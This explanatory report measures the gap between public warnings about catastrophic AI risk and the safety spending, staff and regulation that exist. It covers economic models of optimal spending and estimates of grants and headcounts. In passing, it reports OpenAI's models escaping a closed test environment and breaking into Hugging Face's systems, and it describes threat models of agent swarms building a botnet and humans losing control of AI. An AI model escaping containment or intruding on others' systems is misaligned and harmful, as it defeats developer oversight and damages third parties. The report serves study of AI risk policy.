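# Measuring the gap between AI risk foresight and preparedness

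## What the gap is and how it can be measured

The gap between foresight and preparedness in artificial intelligence (AI) is the difference between the protection that would be needed if public warnings about AI were right and the protection that exists. Since 2023, scientists, company heads and government-backed panels have warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The dangers they describe include cyberattacks, help for people who want to make biological weapons, and systems that escape their developers' control. Many of those giving the warnings work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They are warning about their own companies' products, and it is fair to ask whether they and the governments they address act as if the warnings were true.

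Here, foresight means an expectation of a risk, stated publicly and specifically before the harm occurs. Preparedness is the money, staff, authority, plans and tested ability available to prevent the harm or respond to it. Heeding a warning means changing what one does because of it, beyond acknowledging it. That causal link can be hard to establish. A company that hires security engineers a month after a warning may have planned to hire them anyway, so preparedness can grow without anyone heeding a warning.

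To measure the gap, we need to know what people warned of, what response those warnings would require, and what people have done. Similarly, to judge whether two fire engines are enough for a town, we need to know whether the town has an oil refinery and what it takes to put out a refinery fire. Those questions are harder to answer than how many engines the town has. In AI, outsiders can find some budgets and staff numbers, but the required response is open to argument, including how much spending would be enough, which economists use models to estimate.

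The required response also changes over time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated in late 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the danger grows as models improve, the gap will widen every month under a fixed safety budget, and it may widen even if the budget grows.

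### The main warnings

The best-known warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories wanted reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI scientists, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the worst risks seriously, but they asked for no particular action. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, came closest to a request in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, where he called for guardrails,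 institutions and "the same level of effort" that the world had put into nuclear risk. That effort could serve as a rough benchmark, though a very large one, but the other signatories had endorsed only the one-sentence statement.

Two months before the May 2023 warning, Elon Musk and many others had asked in a letter for a pause in AI development (*Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology*, Los Angeles Times, 2023). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) later argued that the idea "made little sense back then" because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. A person can accept a warning, as Amodei did in May 2023, and still reject the response that others attach to it, so any score has to measure the two separately.

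Governments back the *International AI Safety Report*, which came out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and is chaired by Bengio. The first edition appeared in January 2025, an interim update in October 2025 and the second edition in February 2026. Nobody signs it as they would an open letter. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and over 30 countries and international bodies chose members for its advisory panel, but the panel gave only technical feedback and endorsed no policy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make no specific policy recommendations, but they offer the standard that a clear understanding of the risks should let institutions act in proportion to how severe and likely those risks are.

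Bengio has been blunter outside the report. In the press release for the International AI Safety Report (2026), he called the gap between technological advance and effective safeguards "a critical challenge". He told Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that it was now up to policymakers to act because capabilities were advancing much faster than people's means of managing the risks, but he did not say what policymakers should do.

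On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI developers published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The letter said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 in early August. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprinted a tally showing that roughly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. These shares are approximate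 because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

The employees' only request was that the US government back an international effort to build the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that they did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and found their language careful and slightly vague. Whether the request was met is only partly measurable. Anyone can check whether the government backed such an effort, but the signatories set no date, budget or test of whether the tools work, so a small working group would arguably satisfy the wording.

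Amodei went further on 12 September 2026, under his own name alone. Amodei took the Hugging Face attack as his starting point and imagined a swarm of AI agents (programs that pursue tasks on their own) with the same faults and more ability. Within 6 to 12 months, he feared, such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

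1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, but the other two depend on other people. Infobae observed in *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) that letting others check one's work is a serious measure but not the same as slowing down. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that Altman said he agreed with Amodei. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's leader Xi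 Jinping dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook".

This warning is the easiest of the four to score because it has a deadline, a scale of damage, named addressees and a promise from the author. Amodei (2026) made it easier still on 30 November by setting out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One is a waiting period before a developer may use a much stronger new model to improve the next generation. Mynavi News reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) that the period would last about 60 to 90 days. Over three and a half years, the requests had gone from none to a waiting period with a length in days.

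### From warning to protection

Several steps lie between a warning and protection, and a company or government can stall on any of them. The table lists the steps in their usual order, next to the three comparisons people most often use to measure progress.

| Step | What has to happen | Common indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Decision-makers treat the risk as theirs to deal with | None of the three |
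| Promise | A company or government says in public what it will do | Voluntary commitments |
| Resources | Someone assigns money, staff and compute (processing capacity) to the work | Safety spending against capabilities spending; institute budgets against company budgets |
| Authority | A body gains the legal power to demand changes or stop a project | Binding measures |
| Tested capacity | People try the safeguards under realistic conditions, and the safeguards hold | None of the three |

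Safety spending funds work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, while capabilities spending funds work meant to make them more powerful. The safety institutes in the second comparison are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Both comparisons measure the resources step. The third indicator covers two steps, since a voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it, while a binding measure is a legal duty backed by an enforcement body. The common indicators therefore cover the middle of the path. They don't measure attention (whether attention alone counts as heeding is disputed) or the last step, which is whether protection works.

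They also share a weakness. Each compares two things that exist today, and neither is the response that a warning would require. If a company spends a tenth as much on safety as on capabilities, we can't call that a gap until someone says what the ratio ought to be. The right ratio is not obviously one to one, since testing a model may cost far less than training one.

Anthropic's actions after the September essay show how far one company can get along the path by itself. It promised to admit evaluators and was working with some by November, though thezvi judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they had not received the full access an employee has. Mynavi News reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks,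 from November to January.

Those are promises and resources, but no outside body has the authority to order, extend or confirm the delay. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches complained that only Anthropic's own documents record the original date, and that only Anthropic decides when the work is good enough to resume. It also found the delay listed in the company's stock market prospectus of 26 October as a measure against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The timing fits a company heeding its chief executive's warning, but it would also fit one guarding a valuable secret.

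### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

A town council can judge its fire brigade using three kinds of indicators. Input indicators measure what the council puts in, such as engines, firefighters and the annual budget. Output indicators measure what the brigade does with those resources, such as buildings inspected, drills completed and minutes between a call and the first engine's arrival. Outcome indicators count the lives and buildings saved or lost as a result.

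Inputs, such as spending on a fire brigade, are the easiest to find but the furthest from what the council cares about, since the money may have gone on a more attractive station. Outputs, such as the number of buildings inspected, are closer, but a brigade can improve its figures by inspecting the easy buildings. Outcomes, such as deaths from fire, are what everyone wants to know, but they are noisy, because a year without a death may be due to a good brigade or to a wet summer.

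Spending ratios and institute budgets are inputs, while laws, commitments and completed safety tests are outputs. Outcome indicators for AI would count harms that people prevented or contained. The worst risks are especially hard to measure this way because a catastrophe that has never happened leaves no statistics, and after an extinction nobody would be left to compile them. Smaller incidents have to serve as proxies. Nolan reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the activity to its internal testing. This is direct evidence of tested capacity, which budget figures don't provide, although a single incident is a very small sample.

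### If the warnings are wrong

All of this assumes that the warnings are sincere and accurate, and a sceptic could doubt both. Forecasts of disaster can fail, and people who sell a technology may gain when the public believes it to be very powerful. In 2023 the Los Angeles Times asked whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. Alberto listed the same reading of Amodei's September essay, which came out two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public for $81 billion. If the danger is small or imaginary, a company that ignores it does nothing wrong, and a wide gap is a sign of good sense. Acting on a warning also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who move too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

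This objection is sound, because a gap does not prove negligence. But one can judge preparedness without first settling who is right about the risk, by comparing people's preparations with the probability they themselves state. A homeowner who says her house has a one in ten chance of burning down this year, but who owns no smoke alarm, should explain why, whether or not the house burns. Infobae reported that a safety lead at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in a comment that thezvi reprinted, described experts as split between those who see a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation and those who see a chance above 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed in this way about a bridge, it would close immediately.

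The same test works for smaller harms. Amodei described a botnet that would do $200 billion in damage, on a low reading of his figure. If we invent a probability of 5%, the expected loss is $10 billion, which we can compare with the money spent on preventing it. The test also identifies warnings that are marketing, because the speakers then either don't believe what they say or don't act on it.

It has limits. Few warnings come with a probability, and the 2023 sentence, the July letter and Amodei's botnet forecast all lack one. An employee's estimate does not commit the employer. Amodei also rejects the idea of a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. That seems right, and it means that a stated probability already includes a guess about preparedness. If someone puts the risk at 2% because they expect strong safeguards,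 they cannot use that figure to argue that the safeguards are unnecessary.

A developer may also fully believe a warning and still carry on. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would be better off if all held back but loses by holding back alone. Experts Nolan consulted agreed that a company slowing down by itself would risk ceding ground to less cautious rivals. This risk explains much about the pace of development but much less about other precautions. A company can admit outside evaluators, secure its model weights and rehearse its response to an escaped model without waiting for competitors, so its efforts on those measures can fairly be judged against the probability of harm it has stated.

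## Economic models of how much preparation would be enough

A low ratio of safety to capabilities spending shows a shortfall only if someone has established what the ratio should be. The ratio can also rise without anyone doing more safety work. If a company halved its capabilities budget and kept its safety budget the same, the ratio would double.

The companies' own choices are a poor benchmark, even though they know the technology best. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the market is large enough, the firms keep racing even though they expect to lose by reaching AGI. They face the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, although a catastrophe would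 hurt every firm, whichever one caused it, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. The share of resources that such firms give to safety depends on the competition as well as the danger, so it may be well below what the danger calls for. Economists have tried to calculate a benchmark instead.

### The price of a 1% risk

Governments already decide how much to spend on saving lives, for instance when they set road safety rules. US agencies use a "value of a statistical life" of about $10 million, which is based on what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not on the price of any particular person. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-1,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million and could expect to prevent one death.

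In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this figure to AI. He calculates that removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to the average American. Yearly GDP per person is about $85,000, so people should be willing to give up more than a year's income. The payment would protect perhaps 40 more years of life, and people could spread it over many years. It would take about 6% of their income a year over 20 years, or about 12% over ten.

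Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by reducing economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The comparison shows only that a rich country will bear a cost of that size when many lives are at stake. Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

The $100,000 would be a fair price for removing the risk completely, which nobody can offer. Jones therefore brings in the effectiveness of the spending. If *s* is the share of income that people spend on reducing the risk, the best share satisfies

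*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption. Americans each consume about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones assumes it is 0.01, so 1% more spending would reduce a 1% risk to 0.9999%. Multiplying effectiveness, the 1% risk and the value of life gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or spending of about 1.8% of GDP. The calculation assumes that people are purely selfish and pay only for their own survival.

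Jones offers the 1.8% as a lower bound, but it is a lower bound only if all the inputs are low. The value of life follows government practice. The 1% risk is well below the estimates in a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median answer was 5% or 10% depending on the question. The effectiveness figure has much less support. Jones calls it plausible, but nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety research reduces the risk of extinction.

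### How the answer moves

Jones then builds a fuller model, in which spending can remove only part of the risk and each additional dollar removes less than the one before. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The danger arrives once, after ten years. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

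The table shows what happens when Jones changes one input at a time.

| Case | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
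| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| The danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78 |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5 | 0.56 |

The best budget rises with the level of risk. As spending becomes more effective, the best budget first rises from 7.2% to 15.8% of GDP and then falls to 12.5%, because less money is enough to remove most of the removable risk. Evidence that safety work is far more productive than researchers had thought could therefore raise or lower the best budget.

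The best budget can be zero, even though the table gives the impression that it is always large. Spending is worth starting only if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of survival. Jones's rough test multiplies the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove (0.5 in the baseline) by the number of years available (10) and by the value of removing all of the removable risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). If the result is below 1, the best budget is zero. The baseline gives 3. The result would be 0.6 if spending worked only a fifth as well, or 0.3 if the initial risk were 0.1%. With the other baseline values unchanged, spending stops being worthwhile when the risk is below about 0.33%.

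Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Fewer than 2% of the runs fell in between, so the best budget in this model is nearly always either zero or large. When Jones allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of runs with a zero budget fell to 13%.

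One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). Jones told Gilson in an interview that he could not give an exact figure for the right amount of spending, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His model supports that claim for anyone who accepts a risk near 1% and thinks money can reduce it noticeably. Many people who issue the warnings put the risk much higher than 1%, so for them the model sets a high standard for adequate spending.

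In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculated how much a planner acting for everyone would pay to make advanced AI certain to be safe. Even at a level of risk they consider consistent with the views of Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks catastrophe very unlikely, the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption every year forever. But that payment would buy complete safety, whereas people in Jones's baseline case spend more and still face two-thirds of the original risk.

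*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions a more basic assumption in work like Jones's, that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. (A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans, and a misaligned one has goals its makers did not intend.) A reader who shares this doubt can put a lower risk into the formula, which still works, but the budget may fall to zero.

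### Adding concern for other people

Because most people care about others, Jones adds one future generation, equal in size to the present population, which raises the baseline budget from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. But nobody knows how much weight people give to those not yet born.

Foreign aid gives better evidence of how much governments value strangers' lives, because they already spend money to save them. An extension of Jones's model divides income between people's own consumption, AI safety and life-saving aid, excluding aid with other purposes such as diplomacy. To be consistent, a country that pays to save strangers through aid should place the same value on strangers whom AI might kill, and reducing the risk of extinction would protect about 8 billion people at once. With altruism set at the level that aid budgets imply, optimal spending on AI safety rises from 1.8% of GDP to about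 4%.

The calculation makes it harder to dismiss the large estimates as the product of an unusual moral philosophy, but its result depends on the 1.8% figure it starts from. Altruism increases the value of survival without making safety research more effective, and if the research achieves nothing, the right budget is zero however altruistic people are. Governments have also come under pressure to cut aid, and under this method a less generous country should spend less on AI safety.

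### Dividing a company's compute

Jones's model is about a whole country's income. Inside a frontier developer, the scarce resource is often compute, and safety researchers compete for chips with the people building stronger models and with paying customers. In the preprint *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks who should give up compute if safety research is to get more.

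The model covers one developer over 18 months. At the start, the developer's AI can automate coding, and by the end it outperforms top human experts. The developer's compute doubles every six months. At "full speed", 50% of the compute goes to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and the probability of a catastrophe, defined as humans permanently losing control of AI, is 75%.

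The danger in any month depends on how capable the models are and how fast they are improving. Safety research builds up knowledge, and each addition cuts all later danger by a fixed proportion. If *H* is the total danger over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A regulator tries to minimize *H* within two limits: customers may lose no more than a set amount of service, and no stage of progress may be delayed by more than 12 months, in case a rival overtakes.

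In the main case, customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the developer spreads the extra safety work evenly, safety's share of compute rises from 5% to 14.8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and returns to 5% about halfway through the gain in capability, the probability falls to 51%. Doing more of the work early helps because the knowledge gained protects against everything that comes later, and because customers lose less at the start, when the models are weaker and there is less compute to serve them with. Slowing capabilities research as well would lower the probability by less than one more percentage point.

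Gan also starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe, which the same policy lowers to 14%. The policy removes about half the danger in both cases. *H* drops from 1.39 to 0.71 when the probability falls from 75% to 51%, and from 0.29 to 0.15 when it falls from 25% to 14%. The probability falls by different amounts because the starting points differ.

Both starting probabilities and the productivity of safety research are assumptions. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 25% is a lower alternative. The AI Futures Project judged that the probability would be 40% if developers had to show in advance that their models were safe. Gan treated this as the effect of a 12-month pause, and set the productivity of safety research so that such a pause would lower the probability from 75% to 40%. Safety research that productive was likely to produce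 a large improvement. When Gan makes it a quarter as productive and leaves the underlying danger unchanged, the probability at full speed is 98%, and an evenly spread policy with nearly three times the normal safety share lowers it only to 97%. Gan therefore describes the results as a conditional scenario rather than estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

The model also takes the size of the sacrifice as given. If a regulator asked customers to give up 69% of their service instead of 11.5%, the best policy Gan found in the main version of the model would leave a 21% chance of catastrophe. Judging whether the extra safety is worth the extra loss would take a model like Jones's, which assigns a value to survival.

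Gan's work is more useful on where to find the compute for safety. If capabilities research takes more than about 64% of a developer's compute, slowing that research sacrifices less than taking more compute from customers, and one developer's accounts suggest that it may be past that point. Gan's model also gives a reason to doubt a company that promises to increase its safety share later, when its AI models are more dangerous, because on Gan's main assumptions the share should start high and then fall. The case for starting early would presumably be weaker if research on today's AI models teaches little that applies to stronger ones.

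### Benchmarks set by judgement

Other benchmarks come from expert opinion. In the best known, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to give "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use. *Science* published their paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in May 2024.

The researchers who called for companies to put one-third into safety did not derive that figure from anything. They described it as comparable to the funding for AI capabilities, so the idea seems to be rough equality, but a company that put one-third into safety and the rest into capabilities would still spend twice as much on capabilities. The third is also meant to cover reducing bias and representing the values of different populations, along with controlling advanced systems and testing them for dangerous abilities. A company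 could therefore reach one-third while doing little about the catastrophes in the main warnings. The call is good evidence that eminent researchers thought the existing share far too small, but weak evidence that one-third is enough or that a quarter would be too little.

The one-third standard also measures something different from Jones's 1% of GDP. A third of AI research budgets would reach Jones's figure of $310 billion a year only if those budgets came to about $930 billion, so a country could meet the one-third standard and fall far short of Jones's. An advantage of the one-third standard is that a company that doubles its research budget has to double its safety spending too. But the cost of protection need not rise at the same rate as the cost of research.

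In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed rules on compute instead of money. As Gan describes the proposal, developers would have to give minimum shares of their compute to customers and to safety research that outsiders can inspect, which would limit the share left for capabilities research. As a hypothetical example, if customers had to receive at least half the compute and safety research at least a fifth, capabilities research could take no more than 30%. The group also proposed limits on which models a developer may use for research, and a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe in any month.

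The ceiling is the only one of these benchmarks based directly on risk, so if models became more dangerous, a developer would have to do more to stay under it, whatever its budget. But somebody has to estimate the monthly risk, and the Project's own worked example shows how much that estimate depends on judgement. A minimum share of compute is easier to check, though an inspector still has to decide which work counts as safety research.

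### Could anyone spend the money well?

If the US government appropriated $310 billion for AI safety next year, it would probably waste much of the money, because good safety researchers take years to train. The sudden increase in funding would raise the salaries of people already in the field and pay many others to do work they were not ready for.

Jones's model assumes that a dollar spent in the first year does as much good as one spent in the tenth, even though more people would be able to use it by then. It also gives a higher yearly budget when the danger is 5 years away (16.9% of GDP) than when it is 20 years away (10.2%), although the shorter deadline leaves less time to train people. We should therefore not read the highest figures as research budgets for next year.

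But safety research is only one way to spend money on safety. Most of the pandemic cost that Jones counts was forgone income, which required no hiring. A developer that delays a model also gives up income, as Anthropic did when it put off training its next one, and a delay can cost almost any amount without any new researchers. Jones assumes that AI will be developed and does not model a delay, but the value he puts on survival would apply to one. Companies can also move chips to safety work much faster than universities can produce researchers. Extra compute has limits too, since Gan assumes that doubling safety's share from 5% to 10% would speed up learning by only about a fifth.

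Governments can also use prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it, as Bengio and colleagues suggest in Science. With both, the government pays only if someone succeeds. The shortage of researchers is therefore a good reason to increase research spending gradually and to spend some of the first money on training, but it does not show that present spending is enough.

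The objection that nobody knows what the next dollar would achieve is harder to answer. The Science paper concedes that technical work may not solve the main problems in time. It argues for more research on the grounds that few people have worked on many of these problems, so more effort may bring progress. That is reasonable, since the first researchers on a neglected problem often find the easy results, but it is not an estimate of how much progress more money would bring.

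Jones's 8.1% is the average of the best budgets in 10 million hypothetical worlds, and in each one people know how effective their spending will be. We have to choose one budget without knowing which of those worlds we live in, and the best choice need not be 8.1%. In a third of those worlds, the best budget is zero. Still, a government that doesn't know whether safety research works can fund some and find out, and even an expensive trial would cost far less than the full programme's $310 billion a year.

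Gan supposed that a regulator had to fix the shares of compute before knowing how safety research works, and compared 13 possible splits. When safety work had no effect on capabilities, not knowing how productive it was did little harm, and the chosen split left the probability of catastrophe within 0.3 percentage points of the best split. But if safety work turned out to make AI systems more capable too, the regulator's choice could be nearly 6 points worse than the best one in the main version of Gan's model. This result concerns how to divide a fixed sacrifice, so it does not show how large a government's budget should be. It does suggest that such a trial should check whether work that a company calls safety research also speeds up its capabilities research, which nobody can tell from the size of the budget.

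## Outside estimates of safety spending, staff and publications

Most of what the public knows about the size of the AI safety effort comes from outsiders who have not seen the companies' accounts and instead add up grants, count employees and sort research papers by topic. Grant totals leave out frontier developers' own safety spending, which may be the largest part of the total. Headcounts depend on which organisations the counter has heard of, and paper counts miss research that companies do not publish.

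### Grants

Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public, tracks 13 funders of AI safety work in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. The figures come from public grant databases and the funders' own statements, with best guesses where data is missing. The figures for 2025 add up to about $566 million. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million of that, or 72%. Most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, so the total depends heavily on their decisions.

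| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Problem with the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | The 2026 figure is for catastrophic risks in general |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | It mostly advises other donors, and has taken its 2026 target off its website |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | It lowered the 2026 total after announcing it |
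| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | The 2026 figure is a maximum and includes other causes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | The 2025 figure is mostly a lump estimate, not a list of grants |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | By November it had announced no awards from its 2026 calls for proposals |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | By November it had published no list of its AI grants |
| Six others | 7 | 178 | Two of them have no figure for 2025 |

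The largest number in the table is uncertain. Coefficient's database shows $324 million in 2025 from its fund for AI, and Manifund added $85 million from a second fund for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient said it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field. Using that figure instead lowers the total for all funders to $508 million. The database also omits some grants, including one of $160 million that Coefficient announced in July 2026.

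Other funders' totals have similar problems on a smaller scale. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* used organisations' websites to classify the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants and put 86% of the money under AI, while Manifund counted all of it. About half a billion dollars is a reasonable estimate for the whole field in 2025, and a more exact figure would be misleading.

Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists gave roughly $9–15 billion to reduce climate risk in 2023, 16 to 27 times the 2025 total for AI safety. Coefficient made this comparison while trying to recruit more donors, but that doesn't make the climate figure wrong. The difference suggests that donors could give much more to AI safety, though not that they should, because another dollar may do more good for one problem than for the other.

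The expected figures for 2026 add up to $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 total. Much of this growth had not yet appeared in grant records. By the autumn of 2026, Coefficient's database listed $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds. Three large grants missing from the database add about $240 million, which brings the total to a little over half of the expected $1 billion.

### Money counted twice and money not yet spent

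Money for safety research often passes through several organisations before it reaches a researcher, so spending estimates can count it more than once. In 2025 Coefficient awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety and has since begun making grants. If BlueDot grants some of that money to others, it can be counted under both organisations. Manifund acknowledges such double counting in its list but does not think it changes the overall picture much.

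Double counting would be a bigger problem if someone also added grant recipients' announcements to the total. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, announced more than $30 million in new commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, all already in Manifund's table. Adding the $30 million to the $566 million would count much of that money twice.

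The other common mistake is to count promised money as spending. A donor may announce a sum, approve an agreement months later and pay it in instalments, and the recipient may take another year to hire anyone. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes by late September 2026, according to reporting that Manifund cites. It had approved more than $750 million in agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, so the largest of the three figures is about four times the smallest. Most of the money is not for AI safety, since the foundation also funds medical research and community groups.

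Some pledges come to nothing, and others are spread over several years or are not made in cash. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced that it would give AI safety $20 million a year, but Manifund found no sign that it had, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website. In September 2026, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. The chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers $250 million worth of compute over five years, a value that Nvidia presumably set itself.

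Wealth that donors might give away is even further from being a safety budget. *AI safety philanthropic capital* estimates that the fortunes that could flow into the field total $310.7 billion in gross assets, mostly from the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. It estimates that strictly defined AI safety could receive $6.84 billion a year, 12 times the 2025 total, but this depends on when the owners can sell their shares, how much they donate and which causes they choose. In the model, much of the money becomes available in 2028. Both fortunes also depend on the value of AI companies, so a crash in AI shares would reduce future safety funding.

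### People

For several years people have repeated that only 400 people work on AI safety. *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* traces the number to a 2022 blog post by the same author, which estimated that there were about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in other work, such as governance. (Two people working half-time make one full-time equivalent.) The estimate was reasonable when it came out, but it has been wrong for some time.

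The same author repeated the exercise in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) and found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. The technical figure is close to the author's earlier prediction, since 28% annual growth from 300 people would give about 630 after three years. Non-technical work grew much faster, from 100 to 500, though some of that growth may come from a more thorough search.

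The author included every organisation they could find that focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence or contributed significantly to it. One reader replied that dozens were missing, and the author, who had never come across the ones the reader named, promised to add them. Academics who spend part of their time on safety are also hard to find this way, so 1,100 is best read as a minimum.

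None of this shows how many safety researchers work at the frontier developers. In a March column for Bloomberg Opinion, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". A large airliner carries about 300 passengers. If the big developers employ roughly that many safety staff, the number is about half the technical count for the whole field, so the two estimates are at least compatible.

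Olson called the estimate rough, and any outsider's estimate would be. Job titles are a poor guide to what people do. An engineer who protects a model's weights from theft may have "security" in her title and be left out of a count of safety staff. The numbers can also change quickly. In November, Anthropic was moving 100 or more people to safety and related work.

Headcounts have one advantage over budgets because a person's working week has a fixed length. A company can report a large safety budget because chips are expensive, but it can't make 20 researchers do the work of 200, at least until AI systems do much of the research. Headcounts will then be less informative. Companies could easily publish some of the most useful facts, such as how many employees spend most of their time on safety and whom they report to.

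### Papers

The most widely quoted estimate of safety's share of AI work is based on publications. In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, searched its database of hundreds of millions of articles for work on AI safety. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that safety made up 2% of all AI research. Among American authors, the share was about 5% of 172,621 papers between 2017 and 2021.

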